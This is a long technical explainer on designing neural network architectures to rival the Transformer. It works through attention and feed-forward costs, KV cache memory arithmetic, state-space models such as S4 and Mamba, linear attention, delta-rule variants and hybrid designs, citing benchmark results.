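# Designing a new model architecture to rival or replace the Transformer

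## Huyen's challenge and what a Transformer costs to run

A Transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly every large language model (LLM). An LLM writes text by predicting one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Eight researchers at Google introduced the Transformer in 2017. Others have since proposed dozens of replacements, mostly because a Transformer becomes expensive to run on long texts. None had displaced it by August 2023, when the engineer and writer Chip Huyen published *Open challenges in LLM research*, a list of ten ways people were trying to improve LLMs. The fifth was to design a new architecture that outperforms the Transformer.

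Huyen found the Transformer "incredibly sticky" compared with earlier architectures, which had gone in and out of fashion within a few years. Engineers had spent six years optimising it, and a new architecture would have to perform at the scale and on the hardware people now cared about. She added in an aside that Google had designed the Transformer to run fast on TPUs, its own AI chips, and that optimisation for GPUs, the graphics processors most of the field uses, came later. That account fits poorly with the original experiments. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) reports training its models on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 GPUs.

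Huyen named two candidates, both from Chris Ré's group at Stanford, Hazy Research. S4, a recurrent design, had caused a lot of excitement in 2021, and she was not sure what had happened to it. Monarch Mixer was the group's latest, and she knew of no other public attempt at the same idea, though there were several. Three weeks earlier, in the announcement *Monarch Mixer* (2023), Hazy Research had pointed to two outside rivals, RWKV (May 2023) and RetNet (July 2023). The group also listed the successors it had built since S4, among them H3 and Hyena, which partly explains what happened to S4. By December, Eyuboglu, Arora and Zhang (2023) could name a dozen such designs in *Zoology (Blogpost 1)*.

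She also predicted that new architectures and new hardware, though both very challenging, were "inevitable with time", and that the same company might solve both because each has to suit the other.

### Inside a Transformer layer

The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the model's width. It adds a signal for the token's position, since attention alone doesn't account for word order. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention sublayer that moves information between tokens and a feed-forward sublayer, which Huyen calls the MLP, that processes each token separately.

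In the attention sublayer, learned matrices turn every token's vector into a query, a key and a value. A query works like a search term, a key like the label on a folder and a value like the folder's contents. The layer multiplies a token's query with each key to get a score, and a function called the softmax converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The output is the average of the values under those weights. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and with $d_k$ for the length of a key, the formula is

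$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from growing with the dimension of the keys. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores make the softmax's gradients, the signals from which a network learns, almost vanish. They also ran attention in several parallel "heads", each with its own matrices, because a single average blurs together information from different positions. Their base model had a width of 512 and eight heads of dimension 64.

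A model that predicts the next token must not have access to that token. The software therefore sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a weight of zero. Full attention means softmax attention of this kind, which compares each token with every earlier one.

The feed-forward sublayer is simpler. It multiplies the token's vector by one matrix to widen it (from 512 numbers to 2,048 in the original Transformer), replaces the negative numbers with zeros, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to shrink it back to its original width.

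This arrangement suits training very well because the whole text is known beforehand, so the model can predict every next token at once. An older recurrent network has to finish one position before it can start the next. Gschwind (2025), in *AI: It's All About Inference Now*, attributes the Transformer's success at least partly to this efficient use of parallel hardware.

When generating text, the model can process the user's prompt in a single parallel step, but each new token after that depends on the one before. To avoid recomputing the keys and values of all earlier tokens at every step, the software stores them in the KV cache, which grows with the length of the text. Each step then involves little arithmetic but a lot of reading from memory. *Monarch Mixer* (Fu, Arora and colleagues, 2023), the paper that followed the announcement, reports that the A100, a common data-centre GPU in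 2023, can do 312 trillion operations a second but reads only 2 trillion bytes a second from its main memory. It therefore needs about 156 operations per byte to stay busy, while language-model inference, according to Gschwind, can require one or fewer.

### The two quadratic costs

Huyen summarised the case against the Transformer in two points: the computation in attention is quadratic in the length of the sequence, and the computation in the feed-forward sublayer is quadratic in the width of the model. Doubling the length of a text doubles both the number of queries and the number of keys, so attention computes four times as many scores. Doubling the width quadruples the number of weights in the feed-forward matrices. The original base model had about 2.1 million weights in each feed-forward sublayer. At twice the width it would have had 8.4 million, all of them used for every token.

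The second source of computation gets less notice than the first, though it is often larger. *Monarchs and Butterflies* (Fu, 2023) mentions an analysis in which matrix multiplication accounts for up to 99% of a model's arithmetic. In large models, much of it takes place in the feed-forward sublayers and in the projections that produce queries, keys and values. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, calculates that when a typical layer is trained, the ratio of attention's comparisons to all the other matrix arithmetic is $T/8D$, where $T$ is the length of the text in tokens and $D$ is the width. At a width of about 8,000, the comparisons take more arithmetic than the rest only beyond roughly 64,000 tokens. This count includes the scores that the mask throws away, and software that skips them moves the crossover to about twice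 that length. The chapter concludes that for large models, the quadratic growth of attention's computation is not a huge obstacle to training on longer texts.

That is a serious objection to the usual motive for replacing attention, but it concerns training. The amount of computation attention needs was hardly an issue in 2017, because Vaswani and colleagues were translating sentences. These usually had fewer tokens than the model had dimensions, and at those lengths attention needed less computation than recurrence. When an LLM has to work through many documents, the tokens can outnumber the dimensions, as the following example shows.

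Take a model with 60 layers and 8 key-value heads of dimension 128, which stores each number in 16 bits, or 2 bytes. (Query heads often share keys and values to save memory, so there can be many more of them.) Every token adds one key and one value per head per layer to the cache:

$$2 \times 60 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 245{,}760 \text{ bytes}$$

The cache for a thousand tokens takes up about 246 MB, which fits easily in memory. For a million tokens it takes up about 246 GB, more than three 80 GB A100s can hold, and that covers only one user's text and excludes the model's weights. A second user with a text of the same length needs a second cache. The model also has to read the whole cache to generate each new token. Four A100s reading in parallel would need about 0.03 seconds to do this, which would limit them to about 30 tokens a second however fast they did the arithmetic.

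Arithmetic is the main limit on processing the million tokens in the first place. Each token is compared with its own key and the keys of all earlier tokens, which makes about $5 \times 10^{11}$ pairs per head per layer. If the model has 64 query heads and a width of 8,192, the comparisons and weighted averages require about $10^{18}$ operations in total, which would take one A100 close to an hour at its theoretical peak. Attention would then take roughly eight times as much arithmetic as everything else in the layers, compared with six or seven per cent as much at 8,000 tokens. The importance of this quadratic growth in arithmetic therefore depends almost entirely on the length of the texts.

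### Monarch Mixer

Most rivals do not reduce the second cost, which grows with the square of the width. *RWKV* (Peng, Alcaide and colleagues, 2023) gives the cost of its layer as proportional to the square of the width, and *Retentive Network* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2023), the RetNet paper, keeps an ordinary feed-forward sublayer. If Huyen meant an architecture that is subquadratic in both length and width (its cost grows more slowly than the square of either), her remark that she knew of no other public attempt was more accurate than it looks.

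Monarch Mixer uses Monarch matrices to reduce computation along both the sequence and the width. Multiplying $N$ numbers by an ordinary $N \times N$ matrix takes $N^2$ multiplications. In its simplest form, a Monarch matrix arranges the numbers in a square grid, multiplies each row by its own small matrix, swaps rows and columns, and multiplies each row again. This lets every input influence every output with $2N^{3/2}$ multiplications, or about 524,000 instead of 16.8 million when $N = 4{,}096$. Monarch matrices cannot represent every possible mapping, but they can represent many useful ones, including the Fourier transform. A Monarch Mixer layer applies them along the sequence in place of attention, then along the width in place of the feed-forward sublayer.

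Predicting text posed a particular problem, because the usual way of masking later tokens brings back quadratic scaling. Fu and colleagues avoided this by treating sequences as the coefficients of polynomials and restricting the matrices so that each token contributes only to terms of its own degree or higher. Later tokens therefore cannot affect earlier outputs.

They then trained a GPT-style model with 360 million parameters and no attention or feed-forward sublayers, and compared it with a Transformer of 355 million parameters. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. After 5 billion tokens of training, the new model scored 11.0 and the Transformer 11.4. After 15 billion, the scores were 9.0 and 9.1. This is a real achievement for such a different design, but the lead shrank as training went on, and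 both models were almost five hundred times smaller than GPT-3.5, which had 175 billion parameters according to Huyen. Fu and colleagues called the work only a first step.

### Three tests for a rival

Sun and colleagues called the difficulty of replacing the Transformer an "impossible triangle" because earlier designs had not managed to combine parallel training, low-cost inference and good performance. Huyen's conditions of scale and hardware go beyond these three requirements. Three tests are worth separating, since a design can pass one and fail the others. They are whether it matches the Transformer's quality with the same training compute, whether it costs less on real hardware, and whether the developers of leading models adopt it.

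Compute is the right basis for comparing quality because almost any architecture improves with more of it. In an early comparison of this kind, Peng and colleagues trained RWKV models of up to 14 billion parameters and found that they performed about as well as Transformers from three families (Pythia, OPT and BLOOM) trained with similar amounts of compute. They deliberately left out models such as LLaMA, which Meta had trained on far more text for its size. This made the comparison of architectures fair, but it also means the result did not show that RWKV matched the best open models of the day. They also trained 45 smaller models and confirmed that RWKV's loss falls with compute along the same kind of curve as a Transformer's. Such a curve is better evidence than a single pair of models, because a lead at one size may not hold at a larger one.

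Tuning complicates any such comparison. Hazy Research mostly reused settings that others had refined for Transformers over five years, which probably put Monarch Mixer at a disadvantage. Changing the fine-tuning settings also moved average scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, by up to half a point. The 80-million-parameter Monarch Mixer beat BERT, a 110-million-parameter Transformer, by only 0.3 points on those tasks, so the result supports little more than a tie with fewer parameters.

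Speed has to be measured on real hardware because operation counts can mislead badly. On an RTX 4090, a consumer GPU, Fu and colleagues found that a feed-forward layer used 95.5% of the chip's arithmetic capacity and an optimised version of attention used 24%. The fast Fourier transform, on which several earlier rivals relied, used 3%. An algorithm that needs a tenth of the operations still takes about three times as long if the chip performs them thirty times more slowly. Monarch Mixer's own operation did much better, at 41.4%, but only on large inputs. With an input of size 4,000 on an A100, it needed less than a tenth of the operations of an ordinary matrix multiplication but ran only 1.2 times as fast. At 64,000 it ran about 20 times as fast. Texts can easily be that long, but models are much narrower; the 7-billion-parameter RWKV, for example, has a width of 4,096. The savings along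 the width, the more original half of the idea, would therefore have been slight on the hardware of the time.

Adoption is the bluntest test and probably the closest to what Huyen had in mind, since developers who spend large sums on training have strong reason to switch to something better. But adoption can lag, because they also have good reason to stay with a design whose software and quirks they know. Two researchers, Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush, bet on whether a "Transformer-like" model will still lead on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027, according to *Is attention all you need?*, a Manifold prediction market on the wager. On a similar question opened in May 2024 on the forecasting site Metaculus, 19 forecasters put the chance at 98%.

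The outcome of the bet could depend on how "Transformer-like" is defined, because some recent models are hybrids, which keep full attention in some layers and use a more efficient mechanism in the rest. Raschka says in *Beyond Standard LLMs* that he could have grouped two of them, Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear, with the hybrids in his overview of current designs instead of where he put them. Since the same model can be classified in two ways, anyone counting adopted models has to record how much full attention each one contains.

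## Replacing attention with a fixed-size memory

Most rivals to the Transformer replace the KV cache with a state of fixed size. A recurrent layer updates this state at each token, computes its output from it, and stores nothing else about the text. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) describes this as a compression problem. Attention is both effective and inefficient because it doesn't compress the text at all. A recurrent model is more efficient, but its effectiveness is limited by what its state has retained. The designs differ mainly in how they update that state.

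### S4: the same update at every token

S4, the design that caused the excitement Huyen remembered, comes from Gu, Goel and Ré (2021), in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces*. It is a state-space model (SSM), a type of linear system that engineers have long used in control theory. The layer treats each channel, meaning one position in the token vectors, as a separate signal. For each channel it keeps a state $h$ of $N$ numbers (64 in the original experiments) and updates it with

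$$h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t, \qquad y_t = C h_t$$

where $x_t$ is the channel's value at token $t$ and $y_t$ is the output. The model learns $A$, $B$ and $C$ during training and then uses the same ones at every token. $A$ and $B$ come from an equation in continuous time, which the layer converts into steps of a learned size $\Delta$.

Expanding the recurrence shows why this layer trains quickly:

$$y_t = CB\,x_t + CAB\,x_{t-1} + CA^2B\,x_{t-2} + \dots$$

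The weight on an earlier input depends only on how far back it is, so the layer can compute the weights once and apply them at all positions in parallel as a convolution. When generating text, it uses the recurrence instead, which takes the same amount of compute for each token.

The difficulty lay in the matrix $A$. With a random matrix, the state loses information about earlier inputs too quickly, but earlier research had derived special "HiPPO" matrices that make the state a running summary of the whole input. Replacing a random matrix with one of these raised a predecessor's accuracy at recognising handwritten digits, fed in pixel by pixel, from 60% to 98%. But computing the powers of a HiPPO matrix took a great deal of computation, and the usual shortcut (diagonalising the matrix) produces numbers that grow exponentially with $N$. Gu and colleagues split the matrix into a part that can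 be diagonalised safely and a small correction, which made S4 up to 30 times faster than that predecessor.

Long Range Arena is a benchmark of six tasks with inputs of 1,000 to 16,000 steps. S4 averaged 86.1% on it in the paper's updated results (80.5% in the first version), against 53.7% for a Transformer. In the hardest task, Path-X, the model must decide whether a path connects two markers in a 128 × 128 image flattened into 16,384 pixels. S4 reached 96.4% (88% in the first version), while all earlier models had done no better than guessing.

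A fixed $A$ and $B$ suit text poorly because they add every token to the state in the same way and let it fade at the same rate, whether it is a name or an "um". Gu and Dao tested this weakness with a task called selective copying, in which a model must reproduce a few tokens scattered at random among irrelevant ones. A convolution can solve the task by distance alone if the tokens are regularly spaced, but not if the spacing is random. With random spacing, a network of S4 layers got 18.3% right, and the same network with an input-dependent update got 97.0%.

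### Mamba: an update that depends on the token

Mamba computes $B$, $C$ and the step size $\Delta$ from the current token. $A$ stays fixed, but $\Delta$ scales its effect, so the rate of forgetting varies too. In the simplest case, with one number per state, the update becomes

$$h_t = (1-g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t x_t$$

where $g_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the token. Near 0, the layer ignores the token and preserves its state. Near 1, it discards the state and starts again from the token. Older recurrent networks used gates of the same form.

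This flexibility rules out the convolution, because the weight on an earlier input no longer depends on distance alone. Mamba uses a parallel scan instead. An update that turns $h$ into $a_1h + b_1$, followed by one that turns it into $a_2h + b_2$, is equivalent to a single update:

$$h \;\to\; a_2a_1h + (a_2b_1 + b_2)$$

A GPU can therefore merge all neighbouring pairs of updates at once, then pairs of pairs, and so on. For 1,024 tokens this takes ten rounds, plus about ten more to recover the states in between, instead of 1,024 sequential steps. Smith, Warrington and Linderman had already used a scan in *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling* (2022), for an S4-like layer that scored 98.5% on Path-X. Gu and Dao also wrote software that keeps the large intermediate states in the GPU's small, fast memory, since moving them to and from main memory would have taken most of the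 time.

Albert Gu and Tri Dao's main result was that Mamba matched Transformers twice its size. The 2.8-billion-parameter version averaged 63.3% on six language tasks, while the Pythia Transformers, trained on the same data, averaged 59.1% at 2.8 billion parameters and 61.7% at 6.9 billion. Mamba also generated text about five times as fast as a Transformer of similar size. However, the comparison depended heavily on the choice of Transformer. Mamba equalled, but did not beat, the strongest Transformer recipe they knew of, which no model without attention had done before, and they tested this only up to about 1.3 billion parameters.

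### Attention without the softmax

A different line of research started from attention and arrived at nearly the same place. In full attention, the weight of a key depends on the exponential of its product with the query, and no finite calculation can split that exponential exactly into a part for the query and a part for the key. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, replaced it with a product $\phi(q)\cdot\phi(k)$, where $\phi$ is a simple function with positive outputs. The query then moves outside the sum over earlier tokens, so the layer can accumulate that sum once and reuse it. Later designs often drop $\phi$ and the division that makes the weights sum to one, which leaves

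$$o_t = \sum_{i\le t} v_i\,(k_i^T q_t) = \Big(\sum_{i\le t} v_i k_i^T\Big)\, q_t = S_t q_t$$

The bracket is a matrix, the state $S_t$, and each token simply adds to it:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^T$$

This is linear attention. If the keys have length one and are all at right angles, a query equal to a stored key returns exactly the value stored with it. Otherwise, parts of other values leak in. If each key in a head has 128 numbers, at most 128 keys can be at right angles to one another, so some leakage is unavoidable in longer texts, as *Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) points out.

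In return, memory use stops growing. Take the 60-layer model whose KV cache needed 246 GB for a million tokens, and give each layer 64 heads with a 128 × 128 state:

$$60 \times 64 \times 128 \times 128 \times 2 \approx 126 \text{ million bytes}$$

The states take up 126 MB however long the text is, the same as the KV cache of 512 tokens. An A100 can read them in about 0.06 milliseconds, so reading them hardly limits the speed of generation.

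Katharopoulos and colleagues reported that linear attention generated very long sequences up to 4,000 times faster than a Transformer, with quality close to the Transformer's on images and speech. Yang and colleagues reported that plain linear attention falls far behind in language modelling. One likely reason is that it stores past tokens in a running sum and never removes anything from it.

RetNet adds a decay:

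$$S_t = \gamma S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^T$$

Sun and colleagues gave each head its own fixed $\gamma$. In their main experiments it ranged from 31/32 to 511/512, so a token's contribution halves after about 22 tokens in the fastest-fading head and about 350 in the slowest. With 7 billion parameters and a sequence of 8,000 tokens, RetNet generated text 8.4 times as fast as a Transformer and used 70% less memory. But like S4, it discards old information on a fixed schedule, regardless of what the text contains.

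Mamba-2 removes that restriction by computing the decay from the token:

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^T$$

In *Transformers are SSMs*, Dao and Gu (2024) derived this update from Mamba by reducing $A$ to a single number per head. Mamba's $C$ then acts as the query, $B$ as the key and $x$ as the value. They proved that such a layer can be written either as the recurrence or, equivalently, as attention without the softmax, with each score multiplied by all the decays between the two tokens.

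The equivalence is useful in practice because the two forms can be combined. The software cuts the text into chunks, uses the attention-like form inside each chunk and passes a state from one chunk to the next. RetNet had already trained this way. Most of the work is then matrix multiplication, the operation GPUs do fastest. Dao and Gu's version ran two to eight times as fast as Mamba's scan and allowed states at least eight times as large. It became faster than FlashAttention-2, a heavily optimised implementation of full attention, at about 2,000 tokens and was six times as fast at 16,000. However, forgetting is cruder because everything in a head now fades at the same rate.

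### Overwriting with the delta rule

Decay cannot correct a single entry. Suppose a text gives a quantity as 3 and later changes it to 5, and the layer stores both values under the same unit-length key $k$. With linear attention, the state becomes $3k^T + 5k^T$, and reading it with $k$ returns 8. With a decay of 0.9, the same read returns 7.7. A decay of 0 would give the correct 5 but also erase everything else in the head.

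The delta rule, which dates from 1960, first looks up the value already stored under the key and removes it:

$$S_t = S_{t-1}\left(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^T\right) + \beta_t v_t k_t^T$$

The number $\beta_t$, computed from the token, sets how much of the old value is replaced. With $\beta_t = 1$, the bracket removes $3k^T$, the last term adds $5k^T$, and the layer reads back 5. With $\beta_t = 0.5$ at the second write, it reads back 4, halfway between the old value and the new. Values stored under keys at right angles to $k$ do not change.

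The update also amounts to one step of gradient descent on the squared difference between $S k_t$, which the memory currently returns, and $v_t$, which it should return. In this sense, the state is a tiny model that keeps learning while the larger model processes the input.

DeltaNet, a form of linear attention with this rule, appeared in 2021 but drew little interest because it was slow to train. Each update multiplies the state by a different matrix, and computing these products one after another uses a GPU inefficiently. In 2024, Yang and others found a way to compute a whole chunk's updates with a few matrix multiplications, using a technique from the 1980s for products of such matrices.

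DeltaNet can replace one entry but cannot quickly clear its memory when the subject changes. Yang and colleagues therefore combined its delta rule with Mamba-2's decay in Gated DeltaNet, which multiplies the old state by $\alpha_t(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^T)$. An $\alpha_t$ near 0 clears everything, and an $\alpha_t$ near 1 leaves the pure delta rule. They tested 1.3-billion-parameter versions of all three models on retrieving a hidden item. With a passkey hidden in 8,000 tokens, DeltaNet succeeded 98.8% of the time, Gated DeltaNet 91.8% and Mamba-2 30.4%. With a number hidden in 4,000 tokens, Gated DeltaNet succeeded 92.2% of the time, Mamba-2 56.2% and DeltaNet 18.6%. These results are consistent with decay gradually erasing what Mamba-2 has stored and with DeltaNet's memory getting cluttered.

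### A forgetting rate for each channel

*Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) as an extension of Gated DeltaNet that makes better use of a limited memory. KDA gives each channel of the key its own forgetting rate, so a head can keep some information for a long time while discarding the rest. If all the rates are equal, the update reduces to Gated DeltaNet's, as *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) shows. A single number $\beta_t$ still controls how strongly KDA overwrites its memory.

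Some evidence suggests that controlling individual channels helps. *Integral DeltaNet* (2026) adds two gates to KDA and compares versions in which each gate uses either a single number or a separate number per channel. The version with separate numbers for both gates had the lowest perplexity and the best common-sense scores. But the models had only 340 million parameters, and the test varied the new gates, not the forgetting rates.

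Chattopadhyay, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Priming*, write these layers in a common form, in which a matrix $A_t$ multiplies the old state before the layer adds something new:

| Design | Matrix $A_t$ that multiplies the old state |
|---|---|
| Linear attention | $I$ (no change) |
| RetNet | $\gamma I$ |
| Mamba-2 | $\alpha_t I$ |
| DeltaNet | $I - \beta_t k_t k_t^T$ |
| Gated DeltaNet | $\alpha_t (I - \beta_t k_t k_t^T)$ |
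| KDA | $\text{Diag}(\alpha_t)(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^T)$ |
| RWKV-7 | $\text{Diag}(\alpha_t) - k_t (b_t \odot k_t)^T$ |

Here $\text{Diag}(\alpha_t)$ is a diagonal matrix with one forgetting rate per channel, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors element by element.

Successive versions of RWKV went through much of this history. Peng and colleagues described version 4 in 2023. For each channel, it kept a weighted sum of past values and the sum of their weights, rather than a matrix, and divided the first by the second. Both sums decayed at a learned rate that didn't depend on the text. Sun and colleagues argued that RetNet's much larger state made it more expressive than RWKV. Version 5 of RWKV adopted a matrix state, and version 6 made the decay rate depend on the token.

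Version 7, from 2025, uses a generalised delta rule. Like KDA, it has a separate forgetting rate for each channel. The vector $b_t$ also gives each channel its own erasure strength.

### Tracking a changing state

Some tasks require a model to update a fact repeatedly. The simplest is parity, which asks whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. A layer could solve it by flipping the sign of a stored number at every 1, but a decay between 0 and 1 can only shrink the number, not change its sign. Tracking a ball in a shell game with three cups is harder because the order of the swaps matters. Multiplying ordinary numbers or diagonal matrices gives the same product in any order, so a layer whose $A_t$ has this form struggles to track the ball.

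If $\beta$ is allowed to reach 2, the delta rule's matrix can also reflect the state, reversing its component along the key. *FLASH PD-SSM* (Carzaniga, Menet and colleagues, 2026) lists parity results for models trained on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested on strings of up to 256. DeltaNet scored 57.8%, little better than guessing, and the version with the wider range of $\beta$ scored 97.7%.

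In *Complex KDA*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) extended this from reflections to rotations. A layer that can rotate its state can count in cycles, for instance by turning the state a seventh of a circle for each day of the week. Two reflections make a rotation, and they showed that KDA can do both in a single update if its forgetting rates can also be negative, because negative rates supply the second reflection. In tests on the orderings of three and four objects, only the version with both changes kept working well on sequences much longer than those in training, although its accuracy with four objects still declined.

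These gains have not carried over to ordinary language benchmarks. With 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, Complex KDA averaged 54.06%, compared with 54.09% for the group's own standard KDA. The model did learn to use the new settings, mostly in its first layers, but Siems and colleagues don't yet know what it uses them for.

Mamba-3 (2026) also rotates its state by using complex numbers for the decay. Its matrices are still diagonal, so the order problem remains. On four tracking tasks, including parity, Carzaniga and colleagues report average scores of 73.0% for Mamba-3, 58.9% for Mamba-2, 63.3% for Gated DeltaNet and 47.7% for a Transformer. Their design, which picks one of several learned rearrangements of the state at each token, scored 96.3%. A fixed-size memory can therefore beat attention at state tracking.

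Carzaniga and colleagues also compared the three established layers in models of 3 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens. Mamba-3 averaged 59.5% on standard language tasks, Mamba-2 59.4% and Gated DeltaNet 58.1%, and all three had the same training loss to two decimal places. The models were hybrids based on IBM's Granite 4, and the researchers kept its attention layers and changed only the recurrent ones. The attention layers may well have hidden differences between the recurrent layers' memories.

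The differences between the designs are clearer on longer inputs. Chattopadhyay and colleagues converted trained Transformers into hybrids, using the same data and the same share of attention layers for each type of memory. On long-context reasoning tasks, Gated DeltaNet beat Mamba-2. Gated KalmaNet, a newer layer that repeatedly refines a solution to a regression problem instead of taking one delta-rule step, beat both.

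## What a fixed-size memory forgets, and how hybrids restore it

A fixed-size memory can beat attention at tracking a changing state, but it does worse at in-context recall, which means retrieving an exact item from earlier in the input. Some of this loss is unavoidable. A memory of $b$ bits can hold at most $2^b$ values, so if there are more possible input texts than that, at least two of them must leave the memory with the same contents. The model will then answer every later question about those two texts identically, even a question about a word where they differ.

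Stacking recurrent layers doesn't remove the limits of a fixed-size memory. *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (Cooper, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2026) proves that a stack of recurrent layers behaves like a single layer whose state has at most as many bits as the stacked layers' states combined.

A fixed-size state can hold only a limited number of tokens, but the limit is surprisingly high. The 60-layer model's 126 MB of states contain about a billion bits. An arbitrary token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries about 16.6 bits, so the states could in principle hold some 60 million tokens. Trained models forget far sooner. The 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 usually failed to retrieve a single passkey from 8,000 tokens. The practical limit therefore depends mostly on how well a layer can retrieve information from its state and on what it has learned to keep.

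### Recall in small models

*Retrievit* (Pantazopoulos, Nikandrou et al., 2026) compared Transformers, Mamba, Mamba-2 and hybrids of about 150 to 160 million parameters on recall alone. Each model received a string of meaningless tokens and a pair of tokens that occurred somewhere in it, and had to reproduce the three tokens that followed the pair in the string. In the harder version, the pair came after the string, so a recurrent model had to remember the whole string before it received the pair. In the easier version, the pair came first, so the model could ignore everything except the match and the three tokens after it.

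On the harder version, with strings of up to 100 tokens, the hybrids learned fastest, reaching 95% accuracy with about a tenth as many examples as the pure SSMs needed. A standard Transformer fell in between. Larger states helped both versions of Mamba, but both still trailed the Transformer even with the largest states. The counting argument can't explain this gap, because a hundred tokens carry fewer than 2,000 bits even with a vocabulary of 100,000. The SSMs seem to have had enough memory to store the string but difficulty learning to look things up in it.

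Adding one attention block after every four Mamba blocks was enough to improve greatly on pure Mamba. Hybrids with more frequent attention needed fewer examples than the Transformer to learn.

Pantazopoulos and colleagues then tested the models on strings of up to 1,000 tokens, ten times as long as any in training. The standard Transformer did poorly, worse than Mamba-2, which suggests that its signal for word order did not generalize to unfamiliar positions. A Transformer without that signal did about as well as Mamba-2 on the harder version, but it had needed as many training examples as the SSMs. The hybrids stayed close to perfect until the strings approached 1,000 tokens. But these hybrids had the most attention blocks, so the result is weak evidence about designs that use attention sparingly.

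Transformers did better than both SSMs and hybrids on another task, in which the model received one token and had to output its position in the string. This resembles pointing to an object in an image or a button on a screen. Models with Mamba blocks learned the positions at the beginning and end of the string first and gradually filled in the middle, while Transformers learned all positions at about the same pace. Adding attention to a recurrent model therefore doesn't guarantee that it will gain all of attention's strengths.

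### How to build a hybrid

Most hybrids place one attention layer after every few recurrent layers. Others run attention and recurrent layers in parallel on the same input and mix their outputs with a learned gate. Pantazopoulos and colleagues set this gate to zero at the start of training, so their hybrid began as a purely recurrent model and came to use attention during training.

The layout affects memory. A parallel hybrid with full attention in every layer still needs a KV cache in every layer, so it saves memory only if the attention half has fewer heads or covers less of the text. An alternating hybrid needs a cache only in its attention layers. With three recurrent layers for each attention layer, the 60-layer model keeps 15 caches instead of 60:

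$$246 \text{ GB} \times \tfrac{15}{60} \approx 61 \text{ GB}$$

The states of the other 45 layers add only 94 MB. The memory for a million tokens would then fit on one 80 GB A100 instead of four, not counting the model's weights. With four A100s, the time spent reading the cache would cap generation at about 130 tokens a second, up from 30.

The counting argument does not apply to such a hybrid, because its KV caches still grow with the text and the recurrent layers don't have to retain everything. For the same reason, the hybrid's compute still grows quadratically with the length of the text. It does a quarter of the attention arithmetic, so the million-token prompt that took one A100 close to an hour would take about 13 minutes, plus a much shorter time for the recurrent layers. Doubling the prompt to two million tokens would still quadruple the attention time.

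Developers have often used training loss to choose the ratio, but Pantazopoulos and colleagues point out that it may overlook recall. As the share of attention rises, ordinary language scores barely change, while recall clearly improves. Ratios between 3:1 and 6:1 are a reasonable compromise.

Zhang and colleagues compared a hybrid with full attention at a more realistic scale. Their Kimi Linear model has 48 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them for each token. It has three layers of Kimi Delta Attention for every layer of multi-head latent attention, a form of full attention that stores keys and values in compressed form. They also trained a model with the same recipe that used only multi-head latent attention. The hybrid did better on every task they evaluated, with both short and long texts. Its 3:1 ratio of layers cut the KV cache by up to 75%, and it generated text up to six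 times as fast with a million tokens of context.

This is stronger evidence than a comparison with somebody else's Transformer, because the data and training were the same. It is still one team's test of its own design, and a training recipe can suit one architecture better than another. But the hybrid lost no quality, although it had been expected to lose some in exchange for speed. Cooper and colleagues report that NVIDIA's Nemotron-H models, which contain Mamba layers, also had better scores and higher throughput than Transformer baselines.

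### Where a hybrid needs less than either parent

Cooper and colleagues found a mathematical reason why the combination can be more than a compromise. They studied tasks in which a model needs both a passage of $m$ tokens from a long text and a small piece of information from the same text that determines what to do with it. In their version of selective copying, the most recent number in the text sets how far back the model must look for the token to output.

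A recurrent model can easily store the number, however long ago it appeared. But it may need any token of the passage, so it has to store them all. Cooper and colleagues proved that a recurrent model needs a state that grows in proportion to $m$ to succeed even half the time on such tasks.

Attention has the opposite problem. It can pick any token out of the passage, but it must also reach back to the number. If each attention layer covers only a window of recent tokens, the windows of all the layers together must span at least that distance:

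$$W_1 + W_2 + \dots + W_k \ge R$$

where $W_i$ is the window of layer $i$ and $R$ is the distance to the information. A hybrid can divide the work. Its recurrent layer carries the number forward, and its attention layer uses it to look up the right token nearby. For this task and a form of associative recall, Cooper and colleagues constructed hybrids whose size grows only with the logarithm of the task's size and whose working memory grows more slowly than the text.

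Full attention can solve these tasks too, so the theorem is about efficiency. The efficiency gain depends on the passage being short. If the required token could be anywhere in the text, $m$ would be as large as the text, and the counting argument would apply to any model with limited memory, including a hybrid.

Trained models behaved much as the theory predicts. On selective copying and on recall with several keys, hybrids matched or beat pure models with up to six times as many parameters. After training on short examples, the hybrids were also about 10% more accurate than Transformers on long ones.

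### Whether attention has to be quadratic

Hybrids reduce the quadratic computation but don't eliminate it. A more ambitious idea is to keep attention and compute it faster. The standard method takes quadratic time, but this alone doesn't prove that every method must.

In 2023, Josh Alman and Zhao Song found that how fast attention can be accurately approximated depends on the size of the numbers in the queries and keys. They considered $n$ tokens whose queries and keys each have on the order of $\log n$ entries, and divided the scores by that number of entries. If all entries are much smaller than $\sqrt{\log n}$, an algorithm can approximate attention very accurately in nearly linear time. Once entries can reach the order of $\sqrt{\log n}$, no "truly subquadratic" algorithm (one that runs in time $n^{2-q}$ for some fixed $q>0$) can guarantee high accuracy on every input. This impossibility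 result assumes the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), a conjecture about a logic problem.

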